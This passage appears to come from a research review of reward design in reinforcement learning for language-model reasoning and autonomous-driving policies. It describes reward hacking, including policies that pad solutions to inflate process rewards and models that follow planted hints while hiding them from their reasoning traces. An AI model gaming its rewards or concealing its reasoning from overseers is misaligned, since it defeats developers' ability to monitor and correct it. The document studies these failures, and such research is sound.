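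Policies trained with self-certainty or majority-voting rewards got worse more slowly. He et al. varied the sampling temperature, batch size, number of responses and penalty for drifting from the reference model, and performance eventually fell in nearly every setting. When they combined the most stable settings for majority voting, the policy still collapsed after about 1,000 steps. In Rahman et al.'s experiments, rewarding self-certainty led to collapse in every setting.

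Rewarding confidence also corrects fewer wrong answers than the early gains suggest. In another experiment, He and colleagues trained the policy separately on each of 25 problems, using an entropy-based reward. Its most likely answer went from wrong to right on only two problems, and from right to wrong on one. Yet training on any one of six problems where the rewarded answer was usually wrong made the policy solve two other problems that it had previously failed. This again suggests that the benefit comes from training on one question improving answers to others.

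Wilson and colleagues' comparison suggests why confidence rewards might do worse than votes. A vote differs from the true label only on questions where the majority is wrong, but a confidence reward favours the same kind of answer on every question. On Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the update from self-certainty had a cosine similarity of 0.90 with the update from true labels, or 0.97 after the researchers controlled for length. On two Llama models, the similarity was only 0.76 to 0.79 even with the length control.

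### Paying by the step

A process reward model scores each step of a solution. Developers often use one to choose the best of several finished solutions, typically by comparing the lowest step score in each. In reinforcement learning, the usual practice, as in *DeepSeekMath*, is to credit each step with the sum of the scores from that point on, sometimes with a discount for later steps:

```
G_t = r_t + γ·r_(t+1) + γ²·r_(t+2) + …
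```

A sum pays for extra steps whenever their scores are positive. Here are four hypothetical solutions, with no discount (γ = 1):

| Solution | Sum | Mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four correct steps scoring 0.8 each | 3.2 | 0.80 | 0.8 |
| The same, plus six restatements scoring 0.9 each | 8.6 | 0.86 | 0.8 |
| Three correct steps, one wrong step scoring −0.6, six restatements | 7.2 | 0.72 | −0.6 |
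| Ten restatements of the question and no answer | 9.0 | 0.90 | 0.9 |

When the step scores are summed, a padded wrong solution gets more than twice the reward of the short correct one. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (2024), Jiaxuan Gao and colleagues reported a similar exploit, in which policies received high rewards by repeating correct but unnecessary steps. They proposed capping the step scores, or rewarding the difference between consecutive scores so that most terms cancel. Both methods limit a solution's total reward, however long it is.

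Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, use the minimum score instead, as developers already do when choosing among finished solutions. They implement it by giving low-scoring steps more weight before adding up:

```
r*_i = r_i · exp(−r_i/T) / Σ_j exp(−r_j/T)
```

As T approaches zero, only the worst step counts. In their example from a real training run, the first three steps of a nine-step response plan the solution and the other six carry it out. The first mistake is at step 5.

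| Step | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.90 | −0.53 | 0.70 | −0.70 | −0.22 | −0.32 |
| Credit from the sum | 2.54 | 1.57 | 0.82 | −0.17 | −1.07 | −0.54 | −1.24 | −0.54 | −0.32 |
| Credit with T = 1 | −0.14 | −0.19 | −0.23 | −0.27 | −0.32 | −0.21 | −0.25 | −0.08 | −0.05 |

The sum makes the three planning steps more likely and every solution step less likely, so the policy learns to plan without solving anything. The weighted version makes every step less likely, and step 5 most of all.

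In experiments on three Qwen models, training with the sum of the step scores collapsed almost immediately. Training with the minimum step score performed about as well as training on true answers and needed only 30 percent as many training steps. Adding true-answer rewards for a tenth of the data produced the best model, which averaged 53.3 percent on five mathematics benchmarks.

Using the minimum stops the policy from raising its score by padding or by burying a mistake among good steps, but it doesn't make the policy attempt a difficult step. In the hypothetical table, the response with no answer earns the highest score under all three rules. Cheng and colleagues also saw policies shrink their responses to a single step or to none. Even with an answer checker, long, highly repetitive responses that were marked correct could collapse training within five updates.

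Averaging step scores can also reward padding, as the second row of the hypothetical table shows. *ScalePRM* (2025) describes a reward based 40 percent on the average step score and 60 percent on the verdict on the whole solution. The policy's solutions grew steadily longer. It solved one problem in 19 steps early in training but later took 39, splitting simple additions into several calculations. In *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025), two methods of scoring steps led to repetitive text, and rewards rose as accuracy fell. A third method, which tied each step's reward to the final outcome, resisted this.

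Other rewards can also encourage repetition. In *Chart-RVR* (2025), a policy that answers questions about charts was rewarded for longer reasoning and wrote the same redundant step several times. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports the same problem in a judge that was rewarded for how well its criticisms matched those written by people. Late in training, the judge repeated identical criticisms, which raised this score while its verdicts got worse.

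A policy that uses tools can put off answering, much as Cheng and colleagues' model did. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026), a video-editing model was trained with a process reward and a reward for the finished result. After update 30, the process reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, because the model kept gathering evidence and often stopped before committing to a final edit. Lowering the weight of the process reward to zero between updates 20 and 30 lessened the problem, while keeping that reward early in training, when it probably helped.

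### Reasoning that supports the answer

A policy can also reach a right answer through reasoning that doesn't support it, and a reward for right answers alone will reinforce that reasoning too. *GRPO-CARE* (2025) found this in a model that answered questions about videos. Ordinary GRPO made the model's answers more accurate, but its reasoning agreed with its answer in only 57.9 percent of cases.

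As a remedy, *GRPO-CARE* adds a bonus to the reward for a correct answer. A slowly changing copy of the policy estimates how likely a response's answer is, given the question and the reasoning trace. The response earns the bonus if this likelihood is high relative to that of the other responses in its group. The paper reports gains over ordinary GRPO of 6.7 percent in accuracy on the hardest test level and 24.5 percent in consistency.

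A wrong answer gets no bonus, so arguing well for an error doesn't raise the reward. But the bonus measures only how strongly the trace predicts the answer. A trace that ended with "so the answer must be B" would make B very likely without giving any reason for it. The policy could also choose B first and then write a justification to match, a weakness that all consistency scores share.

Rahman and colleagues measured the same kind of support in language models, using an LLM judge to decide whether each trace contained what was needed to justify its answer. When they trained on eight mathematics problems with true answers, Llama-3.2-3B neared its maximum reward after 55 steps and Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B after 302. But far fewer of Llama's correct answers had traces that supported them, and Llama improved much less on new problems. The researchers conclude that Llama was memorising answers.

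Training before reinforcement learning made a large difference. Rahman and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on 43,500 problems, with either full reasoning traces or final solutions only. During later reinforcement learning, the version trained on full traces produced better-supported answers, and only that version improved under majority voting. They call this support faithfulness, but as in *C2-Faith*, the judge checked whether the trace supported the answer, not whether the answer came from the trace.

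Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic came closer to testing that in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). They asked models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured answer A. If a model switched to the hinted answer when the hint was included, the hint had evidently influenced it, and a faithful reasoning trace should mention the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 percent of such cases on average, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39 percent.

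They also tracked faithfulness during reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct outcomes. It improved early in training, then levelled off at 28 percent on one set of questions and 20 percent on a harder one. They also built six training environments in which the hints pointed to wrong answers that earned the reward. The policies learned to follow the hints on more than 99 percent of prompts, but in five of the six environments they mentioned the hints less than 2 percent of the time. A developer reading the traces would have missed nearly all of this reward hacking, even though training had not penalised the policies for admitting it. Penalising reasoning that looks bad can make the problem worse, because a policy may learn to hide its misbehaviour rather than stop.

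Training a model to admit such influences directly has worked better. In *Teaching Models to Verbalize Reward Hacking in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025), Turpin and colleagues fine-tuned a model to acknowledge misleading hints, then trained it with reinforcement learning in an environment that rewarded following them. Afterward, 6 percent of its responses exploited a hint without saying so, compared with 88 percent for a model that had skipped the fine-tuning. The fine-tuned model still exploited the hints. The researchers had also chosen in advance which kind of influence it would learn to admit, and they could check its admissions only because they had planted the hints themselves.

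## Training experiments in driving: adding and removing rewards

Driving experiments have an advantage over most of the language experiments because a planned path can be measured. Researchers can reward a policy's reasoning, or that reasoning's agreement with the path, and then check whether the path improved. *Alpamayo-R1* contains the clearest such experiment, in which NVIDIA trained the same small model with one, two and three rewards.

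### Three rewards on one small model

For the first reward, a large reasoning model grades how well the policy's trace matches a reference trace, on a scale from 0 to 5. A 5 means the behaviour and its causes fully match the reference. A 3 means the behaviour is roughly right but the reasoning is incomplete or slightly wrong, and a 0 means the trace is unrelated to the reference or its opposite.

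Models such as GPT-5 wrote most of the reference traces, and people labelled or verified about a tenth. When the labelling model chose the driving decision for a trace, it could see the six seconds of video that followed. The reference therefore records what the human driver did, and a policy that matches it is describing human behaviour.

The second reward comes from the rule that compares the manoeuvre announced in the trace with the meta-actions in the planned path. The reward is 1 only if both speed and steering match. It is 0 if the software that parses the trace can't recognise a manoeuvre, for example because the wording is too vague.

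The third reward depends only on the trajectory. It penalises distance from the human driver's path, collisions with obstacles, and jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, which passengers feel as a jolt.

NVIDIA tested combinations of these rewards on a model with 0.5 billion parameters:

| Training | ADE | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
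| + reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| + reasoning and consistency | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| + reasoning, consistency and safety | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

The figures are for the most likely of six sampled outputs per scene, and the judge that supplied the reward also assigned the grades. The results have no error bars, so differences as small as 2 centimetres or 0.1 of a grade mean little.

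### Hacking, or better traces with the same driving?

The run with only the reasoning reward looks like reward hacking. The grade rose by 45 percent while the path moved slightly further from the human driver's and agreed less often with the trace. *Alpamayo-R1* suggests that the policy learned to write fluent explanations with no causal connection to its driving.

But the grade is meant to measure whether a trace matches the reference, and the traces may really have come to match it. Agreement with the path can fall even when traces improve. Suppose that the planned path is right in 53 of 100 scenes. Before training, the trace and path agree in 62 scenes. Both are right in 45 of these, and both make the same mistake in the other 17, such as ignoring a construction barrier. Suppose training then corrects every trace but doesn't change any path. The trace and path now disagree in the 17 scenes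 where they shared a mistake, and they newly agree in the eight scenes where only the path was right. Agreement falls to 53, as in the experiment, even though every trace is now correct and the driving is no worse.

The consistency score could also have fallen because the reasoning reward taught the policy to phrase its plans in ways that the parser didn't recognise, even if their meaning hadn't changed. Or the policy may have learned to get higher grades from the judge without reasoning better. Grades from a second judge and the share of traces that the parser rejected would help to separate these possibilities. The driving didn't get worse in every respect. Close encounters fell from 6.9 to 5.8 percent in this run, even though its reward had no safety term.

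The gain from adding the consistency reward is easier to trust, because neither reward in that run measured distance from the human driver's path. ADE fell to 1.92 metres, 9 percent below its level after SFT. A plausible reason is that the grade pulls the trace towards what the human driver did, and the consistency reward pulls the path towards the trace. Grading the trace against a reference keeps it from drifting to match whatever the car was going to do anyway, which is the main weakness of rewarding self-agreement.

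One of the paper's examples fits this explanation. At a stop sign, the SFT model correctly wrote in its trace that the car should slow down, stop and then accelerate, but its planned path stopped halfway and never resumed. After training with the consistency reward, the model's planned path followed the whole sequence.

Some of the rise in consistency from 0.53 to 0.85 could still come from traces that adapted to the path. The comparison doesn't include a run with the consistency reward alone, which would have been informative because nothing would have tied the trace to the reference. A consistency score also can't establish whether the trace causes the path; that requires intervention tests.

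The safety reward nearly halved close encounters compared with SFT, from 6.9 to 3.7 percent, while the other measures barely worsened. The reward penalises collisions directly, so this improvement is close to what it trains for, but it is also close to what a passenger would want. The paper's closed-loop simulations, in which the model's earlier choices affect what it sees next, compare a model that writes traces with one that doesn't, so they don't isolate the effect of any of the three rewards.

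### What an agreement rule reads

Four papers from 2026 use the same basic idea with different rules. In *DriveMA*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to give one speed label and one direction label for the next five seconds, such as "accelerate" and "left turn", and then plan five points one second apart. The model writes no reasoning trace. A rule derives labels from the planned path and compares them with the stated ones. Any path whose speed rises by at least about 0.43 metres per second each second counts as accelerating, so a gentle start and a hard launch score the same. The rule also merges turns with lane changes, because the path alone is often not enough to distinguish them. A model that states a left turn but plans only a move into the left lane can therefore get full marks for direction.

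In *WorkDrive*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to drive through roadworks. The model writes a reasoning trace, chooses one of five steering labels from "sharp steer left" to "sharp steer right", and plans a path as points in the camera image. A reward rule calculates the path's average curvature and gives 1 if the label matches it, 0.5 if the direction matches but the sharpness doesn't, and 0 otherwise. Neither speed nor the content of the trace affects the score. The trace only has to be present, so the model could write nonsense there without losing any reward.

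Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cognitive Dual-Process Planning for Autonomous Driving with Structured Scene Knowledge*, check much more of the reasoning. Their planner answers directly in simple scenes and writes structured reasoning in complex ones, with fields for road conditions, critical objects, available lanes and the intended manoeuvre, followed by a meta-action. Nine rules compare the fields with the action. For instance, if the planner reports a red light for its lane, it must stop, and if it marks something important as uncertain, it must not accelerate. Another rule penalises braking without a reported reason. The planner produces no trajectory, so nothing checks whether a car could carry out the action.

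*STEER* (2026) also lets its model choose between reasoning and answering directly. When the model reasons, its trace ends with a decision about speed and path, and a rule gives a reward of 1 if both match the planned trajectory. The rest of the trace, which covers nearby obstacles and road boundaries, doesn't affect this reward.

| Work | The rule compares | The rule ignores | Agreement without and with the reward |
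|---|---|---|---|
| *Alpamayo-R1* | Announced manoeuvre and planned path | Stated causes | 53% → 85% |
| Zheng and colleagues | Speed and direction labels and planned path | Timing within five seconds, turn or lane change | 88.5% → 98.8% |
| Jiang and colleagues | Steering label and average curvature | Speed, all of the reasoning text | 80.2% → 100% |
| Yang and colleagues | Stated scene and intention and chosen manoeuvre | Whether the stated scene is real | 71.5% → 97.0% |
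| *STEER* | Stated decision and planned path | Stated obstacles and boundaries | No figure |

None of these rules uses the camera image, unlike the trained critic of Foutter and colleagues. The scores in the last column are also weak evidence about driving, because they come from the same kind of rule that supplied the reward.

### Does the driving improve?

Ordinary GRPO gives every token in an output the same advantage, so a consistency reward can change the stated plan as easily as the trajectory. Zheng and colleagues instead calculate separate advantages for the plan and the trajectory. The consistency reward applies only to the trajectory tokens, while a separate reward for choosing the human driver's meta-action applies to the plan tokens. Both parts share one network, so the plan could still shift indirectly, but training no longer directly rewards the policy for rewriting its plan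 to match its trajectory.

The main driving measure is the Rater Feedback Score, which is based on experts' ratings of trajectories and also serves as the trajectory reward. Average displacement error (ADE) is not part of the reward.

| Rewards used | Rater score | Rater score, challenging subset | ADE over 5 s | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 7.893 | 7.189 | 2.774 m | 91.3% |
| Trajectory | 8.009 | 7.146 | 2.627 m | 88.5% |
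| Trajectory and consistency | 8.052 | 7.029 | 2.674 m | 98.8% |
| Trajectory and meta-action | 8.038 | 7.018 | 2.646 m | 91.3% |
| All three | 8.060 | 7.251 | 2.616 m | 98.8% |

The trajectory reward alone produced most of the improvement in driving, but agreement fell. Adding the consistency reward raised agreement by ten percentage points but made average displacement error (ADE) about 5 centimetres worse. When the meta-action reward was also used, adding the consistency reward improved ADE by 3 centimetres. The full combination has the best driving scores, but the consistency reward's own effect on driving is small, and whether it helps or hurts depends on which other rewards are used.

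On every measure, ordinary GRPO with all three rewards did worse than the version with separate advantages. Its agreement was 96.0 percent, its rater score 7.978 and its ADE 2.660 metres. This result supports applying each reward only to the part of the output it concerns, though it doesn't prove that the ordinary version was rewriting its plans.

Jiang and colleagues ran the purest test of a consistency reward, because they used no other reward. They multiplied it by a check that the output had the right format, and dropped the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model. In principle, the policy could have reached a perfect score by outputting "go straight" and a nearly straight planned path in every scene.

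The experiment used four starting models, which differed in which AI model had written the reasoning examples for SFT and in whether that model had received a list of detected objects and their positions. The arrows run from before to after reinforcement learning. Errors are in image pixels because the dataset has no road coordinates.

| Source of reasoning examples | ADE, first 5 points | ADE, first 10 | ADE, all 15 | Collisions | Agreement |
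|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 with object list | 0.72 → 0.74 | 3.52 → 3.64 | 11.01 → 10.68 | 11.49% → 7.03% | 80.2% → 100% |
| GPT-5.2 without | 0.75 → 0.72 | 3.68 → 3.70 | 11.37 → 11.08 | 10.74% → 7.82% | 79.6% → 99.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B with object list | 0.81 → 0.79 | 3.82 → 3.68 | 11.58 → 10.81 | 8.39% → 7.43% | 79.2% → 100% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B without | 0.82 → 0.80 | 3.86 → 3.70 | 11.66 → 11.03 | 8.90% → 7.99% | 78.9% → 98.1% |

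Collisions and the error over all 15 points fell in all four runs, though neither was part of the reward. The headline result, from the first row, is less typical because its near-term errors got slightly worse and its 39 percent drop in collisions was the largest of the four. In the two runs with Qwen's examples, collisions fell by only 10 and 11 percent.

A complete collapse into "go straight" is therefore unlikely. The rule counts roughly the middle half of the training paths as straight, so a policy that always went straight would be wrong about half the time, and its long-range errors should have grown. A partial drift toward "go straight" is harder to rule out. Before reinforcement learning, most disagreements occurred when the model announced a turn but planned a straight path. The policy could have resolved these by changing the label, which would improve agreement without improving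 the driving. Counting how often the trained model chose each label would help settle this.

These gains fit the theory, because a consistency reward amplifies whatever the policy already tends to do, and a policy that has just learned from human paths tends to do the right thing in most scenes. Rewarding agreement can then help for a while, as majority voting did in mathematics. Jiang and colleagues trained for only one pass over 14,331 examples, so their results don't show whether a longer run would end in the same kind of collapse. The study also lacks a control run with an uninformative reward, which would be useful because reinforcement learning updated the whole network, while SFT had trained only a small set of added weights.

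In the three papers with trajectories, consistency rewards brought clear gains in *Alpamayo-R1* and for Jiang and colleagues, where no other reward in the run scored the path. They added little for Zheng and colleagues, where a trajectory reward already scored it. Rewarding agreement with a mostly correct plan may partly substitute for scoring the driving itself, but this is only a hypothesis because the models, datasets and error measures all differ.

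### Consistent and wrong

Yang and colleagues showed experimentally how far agreement and correctness can diverge. They measured how often the planner chose both the right speed and the right steering action on 574 test scenes, and how often its output passed all the rules on the complex ones.

| Training of the 4-billion-parameter model | Right manoeuvre | Passed all rules |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17.8% | 72.2% |
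| SFT | 70.7% | 62.2% |
| Reinforcement learning without SFT | 42.5% | 85.8% |
| SFT, then RL without the consistency and risk rewards | 75.6% | 71.5% |
| SFT, then RL with an LLM judge | 77.2% | 90.7% |
| SFT, then RL with all the rule-based rewards | 80.1% | 97.2% |

SFT made the planner four times as accurate but less consistent. Reinforcement learning without SFT produced a consistent but inaccurate planner, which passed the rules on 86 percent of complex scenes but chose the wrong manoeuvre on most test scenes. A developer who looked only at consistency would have preferred both that planner and the untrained model to the SFT model.

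The full reward raised both figures. Adding the consistency reward to the basic one raised accuracy from 75.6 to 79.3 percent, but the consistency reward also gives credit for correctly identifying objects in the scene, so the gain may not come from consistency. The basic reward already includes credit for the right manoeuvre. The test scenes were new to the planner, but the reward at least partly covers every measure in the comparison.

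Rewarding correct perception is sensible because the rules apply only to what the planner reports. A planner that fails to mention a pedestrian can accelerate without breaking the rule about pedestrians. This planner showed no sign of learning to omit objects. Its score for listing the right objects rose from 77.7 to 90.3 when the consistency reward was added. The score fell to 88.5 after the addition of a caution reward, which also rewards the planner for expressing uncertainty where appropriate.

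To check the rules, two people judged the consistency of 585 training annotations, and the rules matched their verdicts on 96 percent (a kappa of 0.73). But the annotations were written before any policy had an incentive to exploit the rules. On six sets of unusual scenes, such as snow and night driving, the trained planner passed the rules 85 percent of the time on average and chose the right manoeuvre 65 percent of the time. It did worst on the set that required reasoning about traffic signs, where it passed the rules 79 percent of the time and chose the right manoeuvre 57 percent of the time.

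### When reasoning itself earns a bonus

In *STEER*, the consistency reward is a small part of the total, and most of the reward comes from the official score of the NAVSIM driving benchmark. For a correctly formatted output, the reward depends on whether the model reasons:

```
direct answer:  0.9 · driving score + 0.1
with reasoning: 0.8 · driving score + 0.1 + 0.1 · consistency
```

The driving score runs from 0 to 1, and the consistency term is either 0 or 1. *STEER* sets the weights so that both kinds of answer have the same maximum reward. But the two formulas are equal only for perfect driving. If two answers drive equally well and the reasoning is consistent, the one with reasoning earns more by

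```
0.1 · (1 − driving score)
```

A plan that scores 0.5 earns a total reward of 0.55 without reasoning and 0.60 with it. The bonus for writing a reasoning trace that agrees with the plan grows as the driving gets worse. The model learns whether to reason by comparing the total rewards of answers with and without reasoning, so this bonus influences that choice.

After training, the model's average driving score was 0.908 when researchers forced it to reason and 0.899 when they forced it to answer directly, so reasoning helped. But if the reasoning were always consistent, it would raise the average reward by about 0.017, and only around half of that would come from better driving. The share of outputs with reasoning rose from 50 to 64 percent during training, and some of that increase could be a response to the bonus.

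The paper includes no run without the consistency reward and no consistency score, so the effect of that reward is unknown. The complete system's driving score rose from 86.5 to 91.2 out of 100 during reinforcement learning, but that score was also the main reward.

### The driving score is a proxy too

The NAVSIM score combines several measures:

```
score = no collision × stays on road × (5 · progress + 5 · time to collision + 2 · comfort) / 12
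```

In *STEER*, reinforcement learning raised the score for progress from 80.3 to 90.2 and the score for staying on the road from 94.4 to 97.3. The time-to-collision score, which measures whether the car is heading for a collision, fell from 94.2 to 92.3. That drop is not much larger than the variation between repeated evaluations, but a higher total can hide a decline in one of its parts.

*When the Score Becomes the Target* (Zhu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) examined this problem in several published driving models. One of them, Plan-R1, was trained by reinforcement learning with a reward close to the nuPlan benchmark's official score. Its official score rose by 3.4 points out of 100 when other traffic followed recorded paths, and by 6.7 points when the traffic reacted to the car. Its peak jerk along the direction of travel also rose, by 0.14 and 0.21 metres per second cubed respectively.

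The nuPlan score counts comfort only as a pass or a fail, so a policy can drive less smoothly without losing points as long as its jerk stays below the limit. Plan-R1's reinforcement learning increased jerk slightly, but the car also stayed on the road more often and planned steadier paths. The training was probably worthwhile overall, though the official score did not reflect the increase in jerk.

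The original NAVSIM score gives no weight to driving in the correct direction. Zhu and colleagues built 42 pairs of paths that were nearly identical on everything the score measures, but one path in each pair travelled against traffic for an average of 8.8 metres. The average scores of the two groups differed by 0.00002. When the driving model ReCogDrive was trained on this score with reinforcement learning, its score rose but its compliance with driving direction fell. NoRD, a model that chooses from a fixed set of human-derived trajectories, improved on both.

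Even a well-chosen score depends on how the simulator turns a plan into movement. Benchmarks such as NAVSIM use a controller that follows the planned path approximately and smooths out abrupt changes. In the smaller ReCogDrive model, reinforcement learning raised average peak acceleration from 1.14 to 2.84 metres per second squared in the plans, but only from 0.88 to 1.20 in the simulated movement. The score therefore reflected little of the added roughness in the plans.

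Zhu and colleagues then had the simulator move the car exactly as planned, with a new plan every half second, in 288 scenes chosen because an earlier planner had tended to fail in similar ones. The change in score from reinforcement learning depended heavily on this choice:

| Model | Change with the smoothing controller | Change when the car follows each plan exactly |
|---|---|---|
| ReCogDrive, 2 billion parameters | +0.218 | −0.236 |
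| ReCogDrive, 8 billion parameters | +0.158 | −0.200 |
| Qwen-Drive | +0.136 | −0.388 |
| NoRD | +0.186 | +0.156 |

With the controller, reinforcement learning reduced the number of scenes in which Qwen-Drive left the road from 66 to 27. Without the controller, reinforcement learning increased the number from 26 to 111. Neither setup is quite realistic, since a real car has a controller but not necessarily the simulator's. The result shows that a policy can come to depend on the system that carries out its plans.

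A rule that compares a trace with a plan has the same limitation. *Alpamayo-R1* applies reinforcement learning to trajectories written as tokens, but a separate decoder produces the path on the road, so a trace that agrees with the tokens may not fully match that path. Replanning can also make the car's driving differ from the traces, even when every plan agrees with its own trace. In an earlier set of exact-following runs, 83 percent of the plans from Qwen-Drive after reinforcement learning had the car slow down between half a second and one second ahead. Yet in 196 scenes, every new plan raised the speed that the previous plan had set for the same moment. If each plan had come with a trace that described slowing down, all of them could have passed a consistency rule while the car kept going faster than the earlier plans had set.

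## A comparison of six training regimes on one driving policy

Reinforcement learning can improve a driving model's paths without improving its explanations. Foutter and colleagues compared an Alpamayo model's output on 200 unusual scenes before and after reinforcement learning. For each scene, they recorded whether the explanation had changed, and whether for better or worse, and measured the path error separately. According to the summary in *Drive the Thoughts* (Yu, Feng and Elbaum, 2026), the paths often improved while the reasoning stayed the same or deteriorated.

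An explanation can reasonably stay the same when the driving improves, since "Slow down for the car ahead" fits both clumsy braking before training and smooth braking afterwards. The scenes where the path improved but the explanation got worse are better evidence that the improvement didn't come from the explanation. In *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026) found another mismatch in Alpamayo-1.5, a version trained with reinforcement learning. When its reasoning trace named a side, its path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes.

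Foutter and colleagues then trained five copies of one SFT policy, each with a different reward, to test which reward would do better. The policy takes a frame from the front camera as input and generates a scene description, a justification, a speed label (such as "yield") and a direction label (such as "lane keeping"). It then plans 24 points covering the next six seconds.

### Training the critic

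One of the five rewards comes from a critic called Pinocchio, a vision-language model with 4 billion parameters. Pinocchio takes two parts of an output at a time and estimates the probability that they are consistent. It does this for five pairs, which run from the camera image to the trajectory. Its training data consisted of 40,000 outputs, a quarter from each of these sources:

- traces that Gemini had written for recorded drives
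- the SFT policy's own outputs, with whatever mistakes they contained
- outputs in which one part, such as the path, came from a different scene
- outputs in which Gemini had planted a single contradiction, for example by turning a crossing vehicle in the scene description into a parked one.

Gemini 3.1 Pro also labelled each pair as consistent or inconsistent, using the camera image, a top-down plot of the path and a chart of the car's speed. To check these labels, four people independently judged 100 of the outputs. The table compares Gemini's labels with the majority judgment of the four, leaving out ties. The last column gives Pinocchio's balanced accuracy in reproducing Gemini's labels on 250 other outputs.

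| Pair | Gemini matches the majority | Kappa, Gemini and majority | Average kappa, two people | Average kappa, Gemini and one person | Pinocchio's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image and scene description | 78 of 90 | 0.683 | 0.475 | 0.500 | 0.81 |
| Image and justification | 79 of 91 | 0.523 | 0.526 | 0.385 | 0.78 |
| Justification and labels | 90 of 95 | 0.832 | 0.685 | 0.720 | 0.94 |
| Labels and path | 83 of 94 | 0.734 | 0.600 | 0.625 | 0.88 |
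| Justification and path | 83 of 94 | 0.740 | 0.587 | 0.628 | 0.90 |

For whole outputs, Pinocchio's balanced accuracy was 0.87. On four of the five pairs, all but the second, Gemini agreed with individual people about as well as they agreed with each other. Foutter and colleagues defend Gemini's labels on the second pair because its kappa with the majority (0.523) matches the average kappa between two people (0.526). But the majority's labels are less noisy than one person's, so a good labeller should agree with the majority more closely than two people agree with each other, as Gemini does on the other four pairs. Leaving out ties also removes some of the hardest cases.

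The second pair also departs from Foutter and colleagues' theory, which compares the justification with the scene description. Gemini is instructed to ignore the description and compare the justification with the image. Suppose the road ahead has both a fallen tree and a slow lorry. A trace could describe only the tree and then justify a lane change by the lorry. The description and the justification would both pass because both objects are in the image, even though the justification doesn't follow from the description. The labels therefore don't test one link in the chain that Foutter and colleagues use to define faithfulness.

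In a separate study, Yu, Feng and Elbaum tested how well language models do this kind of judging. They collected 100 outputs from Alpamayo-1.5 whose traces were sound, and people found that the path failed to carry out the trace in 26 of them. Four language models, not including Gemini, then tried to find those 26. Given only the path's coordinates and speeds, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 and raised 15 false alarms. Given the path's position relative to the lane, it found 21 and raised four. All four judges improved with the lane information, mainly because they no longer mistook a bend in the road for a sideways manoeuvre. In one example, a car correctly nudged left within its lane but ended up 6.6 metres to the right of its original heading because the road curved.

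Gemini's top-down plot contains no lanes, but it is instructed to allow for bends visible in the camera image, so it may avoid some of these errors. A simple rule may not be better. A rule that Yu, Feng and Elbaum modelled on *Alpamayo-R1*'s found only nine of the 26 failures and raised 13 false alarms, though their reconstruction may differ from the original.

### The five rewards

All five copies were trained with GRPO on about 100,000 American scenes, with 16 outputs per scene and no penalty for drifting from the starting model.

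The simplest reward was negative ADE, so a path closer to the human driver's received a higher reward. For the second reward, a vision-language model with no special training graded each output from 0 to 5, using the grading instructions from *Alpamayo-R1*. It compared the policy's trace and path with a reference trace and the human driver's path.

The other three rewards were

```
self-prediction:  tanh( 10 · [ log p(own path | image, trace) − log p(own path | image) ] )
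swap:             tanh( 10 · [ p̄(own path | image, trace) − average p̄(own path | image, other trace) ] )
Pinocchio:        −ADE + Σ log P(pair is consistent) + format
```

p is the probability that the policy assigns to the whole path it has planned, and p̄ is a typical probability per point. tanh maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. "Trace" covers everything written before the path, including the two labels.

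The self-prediction reward measures how much the trace raises the policy's confidence in its own path. The swap reward replaces the trace with five others that call for a different manoeuvre, and rewards the policy if its path becomes less likely. This is close to training directly on the trace's influence.

The Pinocchio reward sums the logarithms of the pairs' probabilities, so one bad pair can outweigh four good ones. Raising one pair's probability from 0.5 to 0.9 adds as much reward as moving the path 59 centimetres closer to the human driver's. If Pinocchio wrongly gives a sound pair a probability of 0.01, the output loses as much reward as it would if its path were 4.6 metres from the human driver's. The format term adds 1 for a well-formed output with exactly 24 points and subtracts 10 for anything else.

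Only the first and last of the five rewards have an explicit ADE term in the paper's appendix. But Foutter and colleagues call the self-prediction and swap rewards "ADE-Reason" and "ADE-Swap", which suggests they may have added an ADE term to those as well.

### What raised consistency

These are the results on about 20,000 German scenes. An output counts as consistent overall only if Gemini passes all five pairs.

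| Reward | ADE | Overall | Image and scene | Image and justification | Justification and labels | Labels and path | Justification and path |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT) | 6.12 m | 27.7% | 48.0% | 68.5% | 95.1% | 60.1% | 43.2% |
| ADE | 4.17 m | 43.4% | 51.7% | 72.7% | 95.5% | 73.6% | 59.1% |
| Judge | 4.28 m | 57.5% | 76.9% | 89.9% | 97.4% | 78.3% | 64.8% |
| Self-prediction | 5.55 m | 25.0% | 45.7% | 67.5% | 95.2% | 51.6% | 38.0% |
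| Swap | 4.20 m | 43.9% | 55.6% | 75.5% | 95.6% | 73.4% | 58.3% |
| Pinocchio | 4.32 m | 61.4% | 69.2% | 86.4% | 97.3% | 82.5% | 71.1% |

Rewarding ADE alone raised consistency by 16 points, nearly half of Pinocchio's gain of 34, even though ADE does not measure the trace. Many of the SFT policy's traces probably already described sensible driving, so as the paths improved, they matched the traces more often. Zheng and colleagues found that a trajectory reward slightly lowered agreement, but their policy started at 91 percent and had little room to improve.

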